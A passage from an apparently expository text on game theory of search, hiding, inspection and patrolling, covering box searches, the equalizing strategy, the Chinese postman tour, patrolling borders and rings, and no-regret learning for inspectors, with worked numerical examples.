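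If slacking leaves evidence only some of the time, a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new, so the inspector should space visits out. Inspecting on fixed dates then remains optimal even for some maintenance jobs. When slacking makes breakdowns likely enough, the optimal policy is again a period without inspections followed by random ones, even though the inspector in this model does not value information for its own sake.

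Random dates also become optimal if evidence disappears quickly once the inspectee goes back to work. Ball and Knoepfle compare this to cramming for an exam. Nursing homes seem closer to this case because they can add staff shortly before a visit, though past staffing records would make earlier slacking easier to detect. If nursing homes do fit this case, keeping the exact day secret is not enough, because a home that knows a second visit within a few months is unlikely can slacken during those months.

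## Searching boxes one at a time

Unlike the inspector in the last section, who chose when to look, the searcher in a search game chooses where to look next. In Bram's 1963 game, the searcher may look in the right box and still miss the object, which could not happen in the earlier example with identical boxes.

The hider puts the object in one of n boxes and cannot move it afterwards. A look in box j takes time t_j and, if the object is there, finds it with probability q_j, whatever happened on earlier looks. There are no false alarms, and moving between boxes takes no time. Both players know all the search times and detection probabilities. The payoff is the expected time until the searcher finds the object. Because any look may fail, the searcher's plan has to be an endless list of boxes, such as 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and so on. In Bram's version every look took the same time. *A Classical Search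 Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook, 2022) extended the theory to boxes with different search times.

### The best search when the odds are known

Suppose the searcher knows the probability p_j that the object is in each box j. David Blackwell found the fastest order of search, and W. L. Black found it independently in 1965. Lidbetter reproduces Black's proof as a picture.

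On a graph over time, the probability that the object is still hidden forms a descending staircase. It stays level during each look, then drops by the probability that this look finds the object. The area under the staircase is the expected search time.

A diagonal across each step, from the height where the look begins to the height where it ends, splits the area under the step into a triangle above and a four-sided piece below. The triangle's size depends only on how long the look takes and how far the graph drops, so the triangles have the same total area whatever the order of the looks. The searcher therefore only has to minimize the area below the diagonals. The diagonals form a chain that runs down from 1 towards 0, and the area under it is smallest when the steepest diagonals come first.

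The steepness of the m-th look in box j is

p_j(1 − q_j)^(m−1) q_j / t_j,

the probability that the object is in box j, that m − 1 looks there have missed it and that this look finds it, divided by the time the look takes. Each further look in the same box is less steep than the one before, so the ordering never requires a third look before a second. The rule is therefore to open the box with the highest current probability of detection per unit of time, updating the probabilities after each failure.

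For example, suppose the object is in box A with probability 70% and in box B with probability 30%. A look in A takes one hour and detects the object half the time. A look in B takes two hours and detects it 90% of the time. The first three looks in A find the object with probabilities of 35%, 17.5% and 8.75% per hour. The first look in B finds it with probability 27%, or 13.5% per hour. The searcher should look in A twice, then in B, then in A three more times before going back to B.

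If looks never fail, the rule reduces to opening the boxes in decreasing order of p_j/t_j. Factory schedulers use the same rule, known as Smith's rule, to decide which jobs to do first.

### Making every first look equally attractive

The searcher in the game does not know the odds, but the hider should assume that the searcher can work them out. If one box offers a better first look than the others, the searcher can begin there. A natural plan for the hider is to make p_j q_j/t_j the same for every box, which gives

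p_j = (t_j/q_j) / Σ(t_i/q_i).

This equalizing strategy puts the object more often in boxes that take a long time to search or where the searcher is likely to overlook it.

The equalizing strategy is optimal when all boxes have the same detection probability q. After the searcher has looked once in every box without success, each box's probability has shrunk by the same factor, 1 − q, so the relative odds are the same as at the start. The searcher's best replies are therefore to search all the boxes in rounds, in any order within each round. These replies all take the same expected time, which is the time the hider can guarantee.

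The searcher can match it with a more careful version of the circular trick for identical boxes. The searcher arranges the boxes in a circle, starts at box j with probability t_j/T, where T is the sum of all the search times, and keeps going round. To see why this works when looks never fail, number the boxes so that the object is in the last one, box n. A searcher who starts at box j takes t_j + … + t_n to find it. Multiplying by t_j/T and adding over all starting boxes gives the sum of the products t_i t_j over all pairs of boxes, including each box paired with itself, divided by T. This sum is the same wherever the numbering starts, so the expected time is the same for every box. It equals

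V = T − (1/T) Σ t_i t_j,

where the sum now covers only pairs of different boxes.

If looks can fail, the searcher goes through 1/q − 1 unsuccessful rounds on average, each of which takes T, so the value becomes

V = T/q − (1/T) Σ t_i t_j.

William Ruckle solved this case for equal search times in 1991, and Bui, Lidbetter and Lin solved it for unequal ones in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023).

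Suppose three boxes take one, two and three hours to search, and searching the right box always finds the object. The hider chooses the boxes with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the value is 6 − 11/6, or about 4.17 hours. A searcher who opened the boxes in a completely random order would need 4.5 hours on average to find an object in the slowest box, so the hider would always put it there. If each search of the right box has a half chance of finding the object, the value rises to about 10.17 hours.

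### Searching without a lottery

In the inspection games with limited checks, a violator who knew a fixed plan could often escape. A searcher who keeps returning to every box can sometimes avoid this problem. Bui and colleagues looked for single fixed sequences that perform as well as the best randomized plan, because commanders may find it hard to justify choosing at random when lives are at stake.

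In an example with two boxes, each box takes an hour to search, and a search of the box holding the object finds it with probability 1/2. The searcher opens box 1 and then box 2 in the first round, and box 2 and then box 1 in every later round. The expected time to find the object is 3.5 hours whichever box it is in, which is the value of the game. Box 1 is searched an hour earlier than box 2 in the first round and an hour later in every other round. These differences cancel out because the object is equally likely to be found in the first round or in a later one.

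With equal search times, a fixed sequence of this kind exists whenever the common detection probability is at most 1/2. Above 1/2, none exists, because the search ends in the first round too often for later rounds to compensate.

When search times are unequal, an optimal fixed sequence can exist at one detection probability but not at a lower one. If the boxes take one hour and four hours to search, an optimal fixed sequence exists for detection probabilities up to 50%, none exists between about 55% and 72%, and one exists at exactly 80%. At 80%, the searcher opens the slow box first, then the quick box twice, and alternates from then on.

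### When the equalizing strategy fails

The equalizing strategy is not always optimal when boxes have different detection probabilities. Lidbetter shows this with two boxes that each take an hour to search. A look in box 1 detects the object with probability 1/2 if it is there, and a look in box 2 with probability 15/16. Four failed looks in box 1 divide the odds that the object is there by 16, and one failed look in box 2 does the same for box 2. After these five looks the odds are back where they started, so the search repeats and the expected times can be calculated exactly.

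The equalizing strategy uses box 1 with probability 15/23 and box 2 with probability 8/23. The searcher's best replies come in blocks of five looks. The searcher can open box 1, then box 2, then box 1 three more times, or open box 2 and then box 1 four times. After either block the odds are again 15 to 8, so the searcher faces the same choice.

Suppose the searcher always repeats the block 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and the object is in box 1. The looks there end after 1, 3, 4 and 5 hours, and the whole block fails with probability 1/16. The expected time E therefore satisfies

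E = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 + 1/8 × 4 + 1/16 × 5 + 1/16 × (5 + E),

which gives E = 38/15. The same method gives the other times in this table:

| Searcher's sequence | Expected hours, object in box 1 | Expected hours, object in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 38/15 (2.53) | 7/3 (2.33) |
| Repeat 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 46/15 (3.07) | 4/3 (1.33) |
| Open 1, then repeat 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 34/15 (2.27) | 10/3 (3.33) |

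Against the equalizing strategy, the sequences in the top two rows both take 170/69 (about 2.46) hours on average, and no sequence is faster. But both sequences, and any mixture of them, take longer when the object is in box 1, so the hider would always choose box 1 if the searcher used only these sequences. The equalizing strategy therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium, and the hider should use box 1 more often.

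The hider can raise the probability of box 1 until the searcher's best reply changes. At odds of 30 to 8 (probabilities 15/19 and 4/19), the searcher does best to look in box 1 first. If that look fails, the odds halve to 15 to 8, and the searcher is again indifferent between the boxes. A searcher who always breaks these ties in favor of box 2 looks in the order 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and so on, the sequence in the top row. One who always breaks them in favor of box 1 follows the bottom row.

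These two replies differ in which box takes longer, unlike the pair of replies to the equalizing strategy, so the searcher can mix them to make the two expected times equal. If the searcher uses the top sequence with probability w, the expected time is 34/15 + 4w/15 for box 1 and 10/3 − w for box 2. These are equal when w = 16/19. The bottom sequence then has probability 3/19, and the value of the game is 142/57, or 2.49 hours. The hider guarantees the same expected time, since 15/19 × 38/15 + 4/19 × 7/3 is also 142/57. With the equalizing strategy, the hider would have guaranteed a search time about 1% shorter.

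Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, explain that the hider departs from the equalizing strategy in this direction because that strategy accounts for how likely a look is to succeed, but not for how much the searcher learns when it fails. A failed look in box 2 nearly rules that box out, so the searcher can then concentrate on box 1. Clarkson and Lin measure this benefit per unit of time by −log(1 − q_j)/t_j, which is four times as large for box 2 as for box 1. The equalizing strategy was not optimal in 3,049 of the 5,000 two-box games they generated at random. In 3,001 of those 3,049, the hider's best strategy used the box with the smaller benefit more often than the equalizing strategy does.

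A hider who can move the object after every failed look does not need this correction, because the searcher learns nothing useful from a failure. Norris showed in 1962 that such a hider should choose the box again each time, using the equalizing probabilities. The value is then the sum of t_j/q_j, which is 3.07 hours in the example.

The equalizing strategy can fail even when the boxes are almost alike. In 1978, Roberts and Gittins studied two boxes with equal search times, where k failed looks in one box reduce its odds as much as k + 1 failed looks in the other. The equalizing strategy is always optimal when k is 12 or less, but it may not be when k is 13 or more. For example, it fails when k = 13 and the detection probabilities are about 21.8% and 20.4%. In that case, every best reply by the searcher takes slightly longer if the object is in the box with the higher detection probability.

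### Finding the optimum in general

Clarkson and colleagues proved that both players have an optimal strategy, whatever the search times and detection probabilities. This needed proof because the searcher can choose from infinitely many search sequences. The hider's optimal strategy must give every box a positive probability of holding the object. If it left a box out, the searcher's best replies would never open that box, and an object hidden there would never be found. Because the hider uses every box, the searcher's optimal strategy must take the same expected time to find the object whichever box it is in.

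They also proved that the searcher needs to mix at most n sequences. Each sequence has an expected search time for each of the n boxes, and these times are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The best replies to the hider's strategy all have the same average time when weighted by the hider's probabilities, so their points lie in a flat set with one dimension fewer. In the two-box example this set is a line, and the searcher can reach any point between two others by mixing two sequences. With three boxes it is a plane, and three sequences are enough. Each of these sequences can also break all its ties using one fixed order of preference among the boxes.

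That last fact lets us test whether a hiding strategy that uses every box is optimal. There are at most n! orders of preference, so we can list the best replies that follow them and solve the finite game in which the searcher must choose from this list. The hiding strategy is optimal in the full game if and only if it is optimal in the finite game.

Sometimes the searcher can play optimally with a single sequence, and the hider has a range of optimal strategies. Suppose a search of box 1 takes one hour and has a 40% chance of detection, while a search of box 2 takes 36 minutes and has a 64% chance. A searcher who keeps repeating the sequence 1, 2, 1 takes 3.06 hours on average to succeed, whichever box the hider uses. Any probability of using box 1 from 8/11 to 40/49 is optimal for the hider, because this sequence is a best reply to all of them.

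When the equalizing strategy fails the test, Clarkson and Lin's algorithm finds the optimum by adding sequences one at a time. It starts with n best replies to the equalizing strategy and solves the game in which the searcher can use only those. The value of this restricted game is at least the true value, because the searcher has fewer options. The algorithm then takes the hider's best strategy in the restricted game and finds the searcher's best reply to it among all sequences. The expected time of this reply is at most the true value, because the hider's strategy may not be optimal in the full game. The algorithm adds this reply to the list and repeats the process until the two bounds are close enough. Clarkson and Lin proved that the bounds always converge.

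In the example with detection probabilities of 1/2 and 15/16, the algorithm needs three rounds. The bounds put the value between 2.27 and 2.52 after one round and between 2.41 and 2.51 after two, and they meet at 2.49 in the third. The algorithm makes the hider choose each box with at least a small probability. Otherwise, the hider would choose box 1 with certainty in the first round, and the searcher's reply would never open box 2, so adding that reply to the list would not help.

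Clarkson and Lin tested the algorithm on thousands of random games with search times between 1 and 5 and detection probabilities between 10% and 90%. They stopped when the bounds were within one part in a million. They also compared the equalizing strategy with the optimum:

| Boxes | Average rounds | Average loss from the equalizing strategy | Games where it is optimal | Same, with detection probabilities of 50% to 90% |
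|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.32% | 43% | 87% |
| 3 | 16 | 0.54% | 21% | 92% |
| 5 | 45 | 0.74% | 7% | 97.5% |
| 8 | 113 | 0.88% | not tested | not tested |

The equalizing strategy is rarely optimal when there are many dissimilar boxes, but it is usually close. In 95% of the games in each group, it guaranteed the hider an expected time within 1.8% of the optimum. It does best when detection probabilities are high, because the search then tends to end early, while the boxes are still almost equally attractive to search. Its formula is good enough for a hider without a computer in games like these. It helps a searcher less, because it gives only the hiding probabilities, and the searcher must still choose search sequences and decide how to randomize among them.

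### Several hidden objects

Suppose the hider puts k objects in k different boxes and the searcher has to find them all. Each look takes time t_j and never fails. Lidbetter (2013), in *Search games with multiple hidden objects*, solved this game. The hider should choose each set of k boxes with probability proportional to the product of their search times. The searcher should choose a set of k boxes with the same probabilities, open those first, and then open the rest in a random order. If S_k is the sum of the products over all sets of k boxes, the value is

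V = T − S_(k+1)/S_k.

With one object, S_1 is T and S_2 is the sum over pairs, so this is the earlier formula.

Now two objects are hidden in the same three boxes, which need one, two and three hours. The products for the three pairs are 2, 3 and 6, so the hider puts the objects in the one-hour and two-hour boxes with probability 2/11, the one-hour and three-hour boxes with probability 3/11, and the two-hour and three-hour boxes with probability 6/11. The value is 6 − 6/11, or about 5.45 hours. If the searcher opens the boxes from quickest to slowest, the search ends after three hours with probability 2/11 and after six hours otherwise, which averages about 5.45 hours. Every other order gives the same average.

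In this game, the searcher gains nothing by changing plans after each discovery. Suppose the searcher opens the three-hour box first and finds an object. The other object is in the one-hour box with probability 1/3 and in the two-hour box with probability 2/3, which is the equalizing strategy for one object in those two boxes. The expected remaining search time is therefore 7/3 hours whichever box the searcher opens next. If the three-hour box is empty, both objects must be in the other two boxes, so the searcher has to open both.

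The product rule has this property for any number of boxes. If the searcher finds an object in a box, every remaining possible set contains that box, so its search time is a common factor of all the products and cancels. If the box is empty, the sets that include it drop out and the others keep their relative odds. Either way, the remaining objects are distributed among the remaining boxes according to the product rule. The hider can therefore guarantee an expected search time of at least V even against a searcher who adapts, and a fixed plan is already enough for the searcher to hold it to V.

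If the hider can move the remaining objects during the search but the searcher must follow a plan fixed at the start, the value is in general higher than V. If both can adapt, the value is V.

### When one box can hold several objects

In Lidbetter's game, the hider would gain nothing by putting two objects in the same box, because one look would find both. But someone clearing a line of landmines finds them one at a time, and a rescue team may have to dig deeper into the same rubble for a second survivor. In *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations*, Lidbetter and Lin (2018) assume that each look either takes one object from the box or shows that the box is empty, so finding an object does not reveal whether the box holds another.

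If all looks cost the same, the hider should make every possible placement equally likely. With k objects and n boxes, the value of the game is k(n + k)/(k + 1) looks, which is 8/3, or about 2.67, for two objects and two boxes. In that case the optimal searcher opens a random box and, after finding an object there, opens the same box again with probability 2/3. A searcher who always chose at random among the boxes that might still hold an object would need 2.75 looks on average when both objects were in the same box.

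When looks have different costs, the product rule can be extended by making the probability of each placement proportional to the product of the costs of the boxes used, counting a box twice if it holds two objects. The odds again keep their form after every look, and every sensible search has the same average cost. But this rule is not always optimal for the hider. Suppose two objects are hidden in two boxes that cost 10 and 1 to open. The product rule guarantees an average search cost of 20.02, but the hider can raise this to 20.09 by always putting one object in the expensive box and using the product rule only for the other.

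Lidbetter and Lin solved the game for two boxes and for equal costs. Kleiner (2026), in *An Exact Solution of the Two-Ball Multi-Look Search Game with Three Boxes*, solved it for two objects in three boxes with any costs. A searcher in that game has 72 essentially different plans that react to what earlier looks find. The hider always has an optimal strategy that applies the product rule to one of three sets of placements:

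| Costs of the three boxes | Placements the hider uses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | Those with at least one object in the most expensive box | 10.43 |
| 3, 2, 1 | All except both objects in the cheapest box | 7.21 |
| 1, 1, 1 | All six | 3.33 |

When the hider always uses the highest-cost box, the searcher can always open that box first. For costs of 3, 2 and 1, the three hiding strategies guarantee 7.17, 7.21 and 7.20, so picking the wrong one makes little difference to the hider. The problem is harder with four boxes. Lidbetter and Lin suggested that the best strategy still applies the product rule to a limited set of placements, but in their examples, the placements with the largest products are not always the right ones.

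## Searching and patrolling networks

In the box games, the searcher can open any box next, however far away it is. But someone looking for a bomb in a tunnel system has to walk to each place, often back through places already searched. Rufus Isaacs's 1965 "simple search game" includes this travel. The searcher chooses a path that covers the whole region where the hider may be, and the payoff is again the time taken to reach the hider.

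Isaacs allowed a region of any shape, which makes the game hard to solve. Shmuel Gal's version replaces the region with a network, a set of points (nodes) joined by edges of known length. The searcher starts at a node that both players know, moves at speed 1 and can turn around anywhere. The hider can hide anywhere on the network, including partway along an edge, and stays there.

### Walking a tour in a random direction

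The searcher can be sure of success only by walking along every edge. The shortest route that does this and returns to the start is the Chinese postman tour, named for the Chinese mathematician Guan Meigu, who asked how a postman could cover every street with the least walking. Computers can find this tour quickly.

If a searcher always walks the tour in the same direction, the hider can choose the last place on the route. Gal's searcher instead tosses a coin to decide whether to walk it forwards or backwards. If the tour has length L and the forward walk reaches the hider at time t, the backward walk reaches the hider by time L − t. The expected search time of this random Chinese postman tour is therefore at most L/2, wherever the hider is.

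The hider can guarantee the same amount on Eulerian networks, such as a ring or a figure of eight, which the searcher can tour without repeating an edge. L is then the total length of the edges. If the hider chooses a point uniformly at random, the search takes at least L/2 on average, because the searcher covers at most one new unit of length per unit of time, and this is the value of the game.

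A tree is a network without loops. Its tour covers every edge twice, so the random tour guarantees the total length of the edges. Suppose a searcher stands where two dead-end corridors meet, one 3 minutes long and the other 1 minute long. The hider should use only the far ends and choose the long corridor with probability 3/4:

| | Hider at end of long corridor | Hider at end of short corridor | Average with odds of 3/4 and 1/4 |
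|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher takes long corridor first | 3 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Searcher takes short corridor first | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

Both orders take 4 minutes on average, so the searcher cannot do better. A searcher who picks the order by coin toss takes 4 minutes on average to reach either end, so the hider cannot do better either. The value of the game is 4, the total length of the corridors. If the hider used the two ends equally often, the searcher could start with the short corridor and take only 3 minutes on average.

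For larger trees, the hider repeats this calculation at every fork, giving each branch a probability proportional to the total length of everything in it. Suppose the long corridor runs for 1 minute and then splits into two passages of 1 minute each. That side still has a total length of 3 minutes, so it keeps its probability of 3/4, and each passage gets 3/8. Any searcher who finishes one branch before starting the next still takes 4 minutes on average to find the hider.

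### When the coin toss is not enough

Gal later proved that the random tour is optimal, and the value of the game is half the tour length, only for networks he called weakly Eulerian, and for all of them. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split the network in two. A network is weakly Eulerian if, without its bridges, the searcher could tour each remaining piece without repeating an edge. For example, if a path of length 1 leads from the start to a ring of length 4, the tour has length 6 and the value is 3.

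The simplest network outside this class has two nodes and three edges of length 1 between them. The tour has to repeat one edge, so it has length 4 and guarantees a time of 2. But Ljiljana Pavlović found in 1993 that the value is (4 + ln 2)/3, or about 1.56. Lidbetter (2015), in *On the Approximation Ratio of the Random Chinese Postman Tour*, describes the optimal strategy as impractical, because the searcher has to randomize among infinitely many routes.

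A much simpler plan, in which the searcher walks the three edges one after another in random order, is nearly as good. The expected time to reach a point at distance x from the start is (4 + x)/3. The worst case is a hider next to the far node, where the expected time is 5/3, about 7% above the optimum.

Lidbetter proved that the random tour takes at most 4/3 of the optimal time on any network. Let B be the total length of the bridges and R the total length of the other edges. Merging all the nodes in each piece that contains no bridges can only help the searcher, and it produces a weakly Eulerian network, so the value of the original game is at least B + R/2. A tour crosses each bridge twice, and a theorem from graph theory shows that it can cover the other edges in at most 4R/3. Half its length is therefore at most B + 2R/3, which is at most 4/3 of B + R/2. The bound is useful because finding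 the exact optimum for a general network is computationally hard, while the random tour needs only a standard calculation and a coin toss.

Tossing a coin to choose the first corridor is no longer the searcher's best strategy when the searcher must also bring the hider back, as in a rescue. Suppose that, in the example with two corridors, the searcher returns at the same speed as they search. The hider should still choose the long corridor with probability 3/4 and the short one with probability 1/4, but the searcher should now take the long corridor first with probability 3/4. The expected time to find the hider and return is then 6.5 minutes, compared with 7 if the searcher tosses a coin and the hider is at the end of the long corridor.

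### Hiders who build the network

In Gal's game, both players know the network. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks*, let the hider design the network. In one of their examples, the hider is a company that stores sensitive data on a computer network. The searcher is an intruder who breaks in at a known entry point and moves from machine to machine, seeing only the machines already reached and their neighbors. The company wants the search to take many steps but also wants the data close to the entry point, where staff can use it easily.

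The intruder can return instantly to any machine already reached and continue from there. Game theorists call this an expanding search. It shortens the search in the corridor example from 4 minutes to 3.25, because the searcher no longer has to walk back.

If the hider has only enough links to connect the machines, the network must be a tree. In the equilibrium that Bloch and colleagues found, the hider builds a "palm tree", a single line of machines with all the others attached to the last one, and puts the data in one of those attached machines at random. The searcher uses a randomized depth-first search, which picks an unexplored neighbor at random and follows that branch to the end before going back.

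If a network has n machines and the data is d links from the entry point, the search takes (n + d − 1)/2 steps on average. The searcher always visits the d machines on the path to the data, including the one that holds it. The searcher visits each of the others before the data with probability 1/2, because where the routes to the two machines separate, either route is equally likely to be taken first.

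Suppose there are 20 machines, and each link between the entry point and the data reduces the hider's benefit by 4% of its full value. The best distance for the hider is three links, so the line has three machines, including the entry point, and the crown has the other 17. The search takes 11 steps on average, and the hider's payoff is 9.68. Attaching every machine directly to the entry point is only slightly worse for the hider, with an average of 10 steps and a payoff of 9.6.

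One extra link can slow the searcher further. Suppose the hider keeps the data at the end of a line of three links and connects the other 16 machines in a loop through the entry point. The searcher sees three ways forward, two of which lead into the loop. A depth-first searcher who enters the loop goes all the way round, so each machine in the loop is searched before the data with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. The search takes 13.7 steps on average instead of 11.

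A searcher who expects such a trap can avoid much of the delay. Bloch and colleagues describe a strategy that first explores machines within a certain distance of the entry point and changes its order after discovering a loop. This strategy takes only slightly longer than depth-first search does on a tree. They did not find the equilibrium for networks with a loop, so it is still unclear how much a loop would help against the best possible searcher.

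### Hiders who move

Isaacs also described a game in which a monster hunts a princess in a completely dark room. Both know the room's shape, and the monster catches the princess when it comes within a short distance of her. The princess can move into a part of the room that the monster has just searched, so the monster can never rule any place out for good.

Gal solved the game for large rooms in the late 1970s. The princess runs to a random point, stays there for a while, and then runs to another random point. Moving constantly would make an accidental meeting more likely, but staying too long would give the monster time to search the room. The monster divides the room into narrow strips and repeatedly picks one at random to search.

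In a small example in *Social Distancing, Gathering, Search Games* (2021), two searchers and a hider move among three connected nodes, and each player chooses a fixed probability of staying put in each period. In equilibrium, the hider here also stays put often, about 51% of the time, compared with about 28% for the searchers.

The game is much harder on networks when the hider can move. Mikhail Zelikin and Steve Alpern each solved it for a ring in the early 1970s, but it has not been fully solved even for a straight line. Suppose the line has length 2 and both players move at speed 1. The monster could start at a random end and walk to the other. The princess's best reply is to wait in the middle until just before the monster arrives at time 1, then run toward a random end. Half the time she runs into the monster at about time 1, and otherwise it catches her at the far end at time 2, so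 the average capture time is 3/2.

*The “Princess and Monster” game on an interval* shows that the monster can do better than this natural-looking solution, and that the value of the game lies between 15/11 (about 1.36) and 13/9 (about 1.44). Later numerical work found a strategy for the monster that brings the average capture time down to about 1.37, close to the lower limit.

In these games, neither player sees the other, but *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2026) lets the hider see the first part of the searcher's route and then move the object once, at a cost, to a place not yet searched. In the paper's example, one location is near the start and two are farther away. Without moving the object, the hider can make the searcher travel 3.33 units on average. If the hider can move it at a cost of 1 after the searcher's first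 stop, the figure rises to 3.65.

That increase is too large for a hider who sees only the first stop, because the calculation assumes the hider also knows the rest of the route. Such a hider gains about 0.10 if the searcher uses the strategy that is optimal when the object cannot move and treats the two far locations alike. The hider starts with the object at one far location and, if the searcher goes first to the other far location, moves it to the near location, which the searcher will visit last.

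Surve and colleagues also consider a searcher who expects the move and can change the rest of the route. The value is then 2.91, less than when the hider cannot move at all. This does not mean that being able to move hurts the hider, because the calculation solves the rest of the game separately for each original hiding place, so the searcher in effect learns where the object was. Even when the cost of moving is too high to be worthwhile, the model gives a value of 2.41, which a searcher without that information could not achieve.

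Their general results about timing and cost are more useful. When the searcher does not expect the hider to move, seeing part of the route is worth less to the hider as the cost of moving rises. In the example, a hider who sees only the first stop gains nothing by moving if the cost is more than about 1.41, because the move adds only that much to the searcher's trip. Seeing part of the route is also worth less when the hider sees it later, because fewer unsearched places remain.

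At the other extreme, the robber knows the cop's whole route in advance. In *Patrolling cop vs omniscient robber*, Chiarelli, Dorbec and colleagues (2026) study how far the cop must be able to reach to guarantee a capture. On a ring, a robber who moves as fast as the cop can stay on the opposite side, so the cop must be able to reach about halfway round.

### Patrolling against an attack that takes time

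A museum guard has to catch a thief who will come at an unknown time and need a few minutes in one room, rather than find something already hidden. The guard must pass through that room before the thief leaves. *Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2011) models this as a zero-sum game on a network of n nodes. The attacker chooses a node and a starting time, and needs m periods in a row to finish. In each period, the patroller stays at a node or moves to a neighboring one. The patroller wins by visiting the attacked node during those m periods, and the value of the game is the probability that this happens when both sides play optimally.

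Suppose the museum has n rooms in a ring and an attack takes m periods, where m is less than n. The patroller starts in a random room and keeps walking in one direction. During any m periods, the patroller passes through m neighboring rooms, and every room is equally likely to be among them. An attack anywhere therefore fails with probability m/n. The attacker can keep this probability from being any higher by choosing a room at random, because the patroller can visit at most m rooms in m periods. With 12 rooms and an attack that takes three periods, the value of the game is 25%.

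Even a patroller who could jump between rooms could not do better than m/n, so having to walk is no disadvantage on a ring. The same is true of any network with a closed route that visits every node exactly once. But reaching m/n depends on how the patroller randomizes. One who tossed a coin in every period to decide which way to walk would often return to a room just visited, and would stop only 21% of attacks in the 12-room museum.

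Alpern and colleagues assume that an attack will happen, but they note that their game can be part of a larger game about deterrence. By the threshold for inspections, a 25% chance of being caught is enough to deter an attacker who would lose more than three times as much if caught as they would gain if the attack succeeded.

### Why a border is harder to guard than a ring

A straight line of checkpoints, such as a border, has no closed route that visits each checkpoint once. The obvious patrol starts at a random point and walks back and forth, which protects the ends less than the middle. With ten checkpoints, a round trip takes 18 periods, during which the patroller visits each end once and each checkpoint between the ends twice. If an attack takes three periods, this patrol stops a third of attacks near the middle but only a sixth of those at the ends.

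Alpern noticed the same problem at his daughter's swimming lesson. The teacher went back and forth along a row of seven children, so the child at each end got half as much attention as the others.

Papadaki, Alpern and colleagues (2016), in *Patrolling a Border*, solved the game for lines of any length. In the example, the patroller should walk the full line back and forth with probability 3/4. Otherwise, with probability 1/8 for each end, the patroller should spend the whole patrol moving between the last two checkpoints at that end. An attack at an end then fails with probability 1/8 + 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/4, and one in the middle with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4.

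The attacker can limit the probability of interception to 1/4 by attacking checkpoint 1, 4, 7 or 10 with equal probability, always starting at the same time. These checkpoints are three steps apart, so a patroller who visits one during the attack cannot reach another before the attack ends.

In general, if the line has at least m + 3 checkpoints, the value is m/(n + m − 1), compared with m/n for a ring. In the example, the border patrol stops 25% of attacks, while a patrol on a ring of ten checkpoints would stop 30%. The patroller's strategy has the same form for all these lines, but the attacker's does not. The evenly spaced attack works only when n − 1 is a multiple of m, and Papadaki and colleagues needed four more types of attack for the other cases, some of them with staggered starting times. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020), which allows attacks at any point along an edge, calls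 the solution "very complicated even for this apparently simple graph".

### Attackers who watch and attacks that last

These results assume that the attacker cannot see where the patroller is. In the 12-room museum, a thief who could see the guard would go to the opposite room, which the guard could not reach within three periods. The thief would succeed whatever route the guard had planned.

*Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025) studies attackers who observe every move. The attacker sees which edge the patroller takes as soon as the patroller sets off. This is the best moment to attack, because the patroller has already committed to the next stop. A random starting point doesn't protect against such an attacker, so the patroller has to keep making random choices along the way. Attacks must also take long enough that the patroller can still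 reach the target before they finish.

Some attacks, such as planting a hidden listening device, continue until someone finds them. In *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment*, Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues (2026) consider a patroller who has to travel between sites and search each one. The attacker knows the patrol plan but not the patroller's current position. The patroller wants to minimize the average time an attack goes undetected at the worst-protected site.

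If travel takes no time, the patroller should divide attention among the sites in constant proportions, giving more to those where detection is slower. The expected time to detection is then the sum of the average times an uninterrupted search would take at each site. If an uninterrupted search would take an hour on average at each of four sites, the expected time is four hours.

A patroller who has to travel between sites must choose how long to stay at each one. Suppose the four sites form a ring, with 15 minutes of travel between neighbors, and the patroller circles the ring, spending the same time at each site. If each stay lasts 15 minutes, the patroller spends half the time traveling and takes about 8 hours on average to find an attack. If each stay lasts four hours, the other sites go unwatched for too long, and the average is about 6.9 hours. The best stay is about 80 minutes, which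 gives an average of 5.2 hours.

Mellor and colleagues prove that a patroller who visits each site once per round should follow the shortest round trip. When the sites are in a line, going back and forth and stopping at the middle sites in both directions is always better than visiting each site once per round. A border guard can therefore do well with the usual back-and-forth patrol in this game because, unlike the guard in the earlier border game, this one can adjust the length of each stop. In some of their numerical examples, however, a different route does better than both patterns.

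## Repeated games in which both sides learn

To work out an equilibrium, an inspector has to know what violators gain and lose. An inspector who checks the same sites every day may not know this but can learn from what the checks find. The inspector does worse while still learning, and two players who learn from each other do not always settle on stable strategies.

### An inspector who learns from experience

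Suppose a violator uses one of ten sites every day and the inspector checks one. At the end of the year, the inspector can work out how many violations it would have caught by checking the same site every day. Its regret is the number it would have caught at the best such site minus the number it actually caught, usually averaged per day. If 60% of the violations were at one site and the inspector caught 45% of all violations, its average regret is 0.15 per day.

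*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that no rule without randomness, such as checking the site with the most violations so far, can work in general. A violator who knows the rule can predict each check and go elsewhere, so the inspector catches nothing. At least one of the ten sites must have had at least a tenth of the violations, and always checking that site would have caught them, so the regret never falls below 0.1 per day.

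The multiplicative-weights rule avoids this by randomizing. Every site starts with a weight of 1, and the inspector checks each site with probability proportional to its weight. Each evening, the inspector multiplies the weight of the site where the violation occurred by 1 + ε. With three sites and ε = 1, two violations at site A and one at site B give weights of 4, 2 and 1, so the inspector checks the sites with probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* calls the rule a soft version of fictitious play, the learning model that Rauhut fitted to the theft experiment.

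The total weight shows how well the rule works. If the inspector checks the day's site with probability p, that site holds a share p of the total weight, so the violation multiplies the total by 1 + εp, which is at most e^(εp). After a year, the total is therefore at most 10e^(εC), where C is the sum of the daily probabilities and so the expected number of catches. The total is also at least (1 + ε)^N, the weight of a site that has had N violations. Taking logarithms gives

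C ≥ (N ln(1 + ε) − ln 10)/ε.

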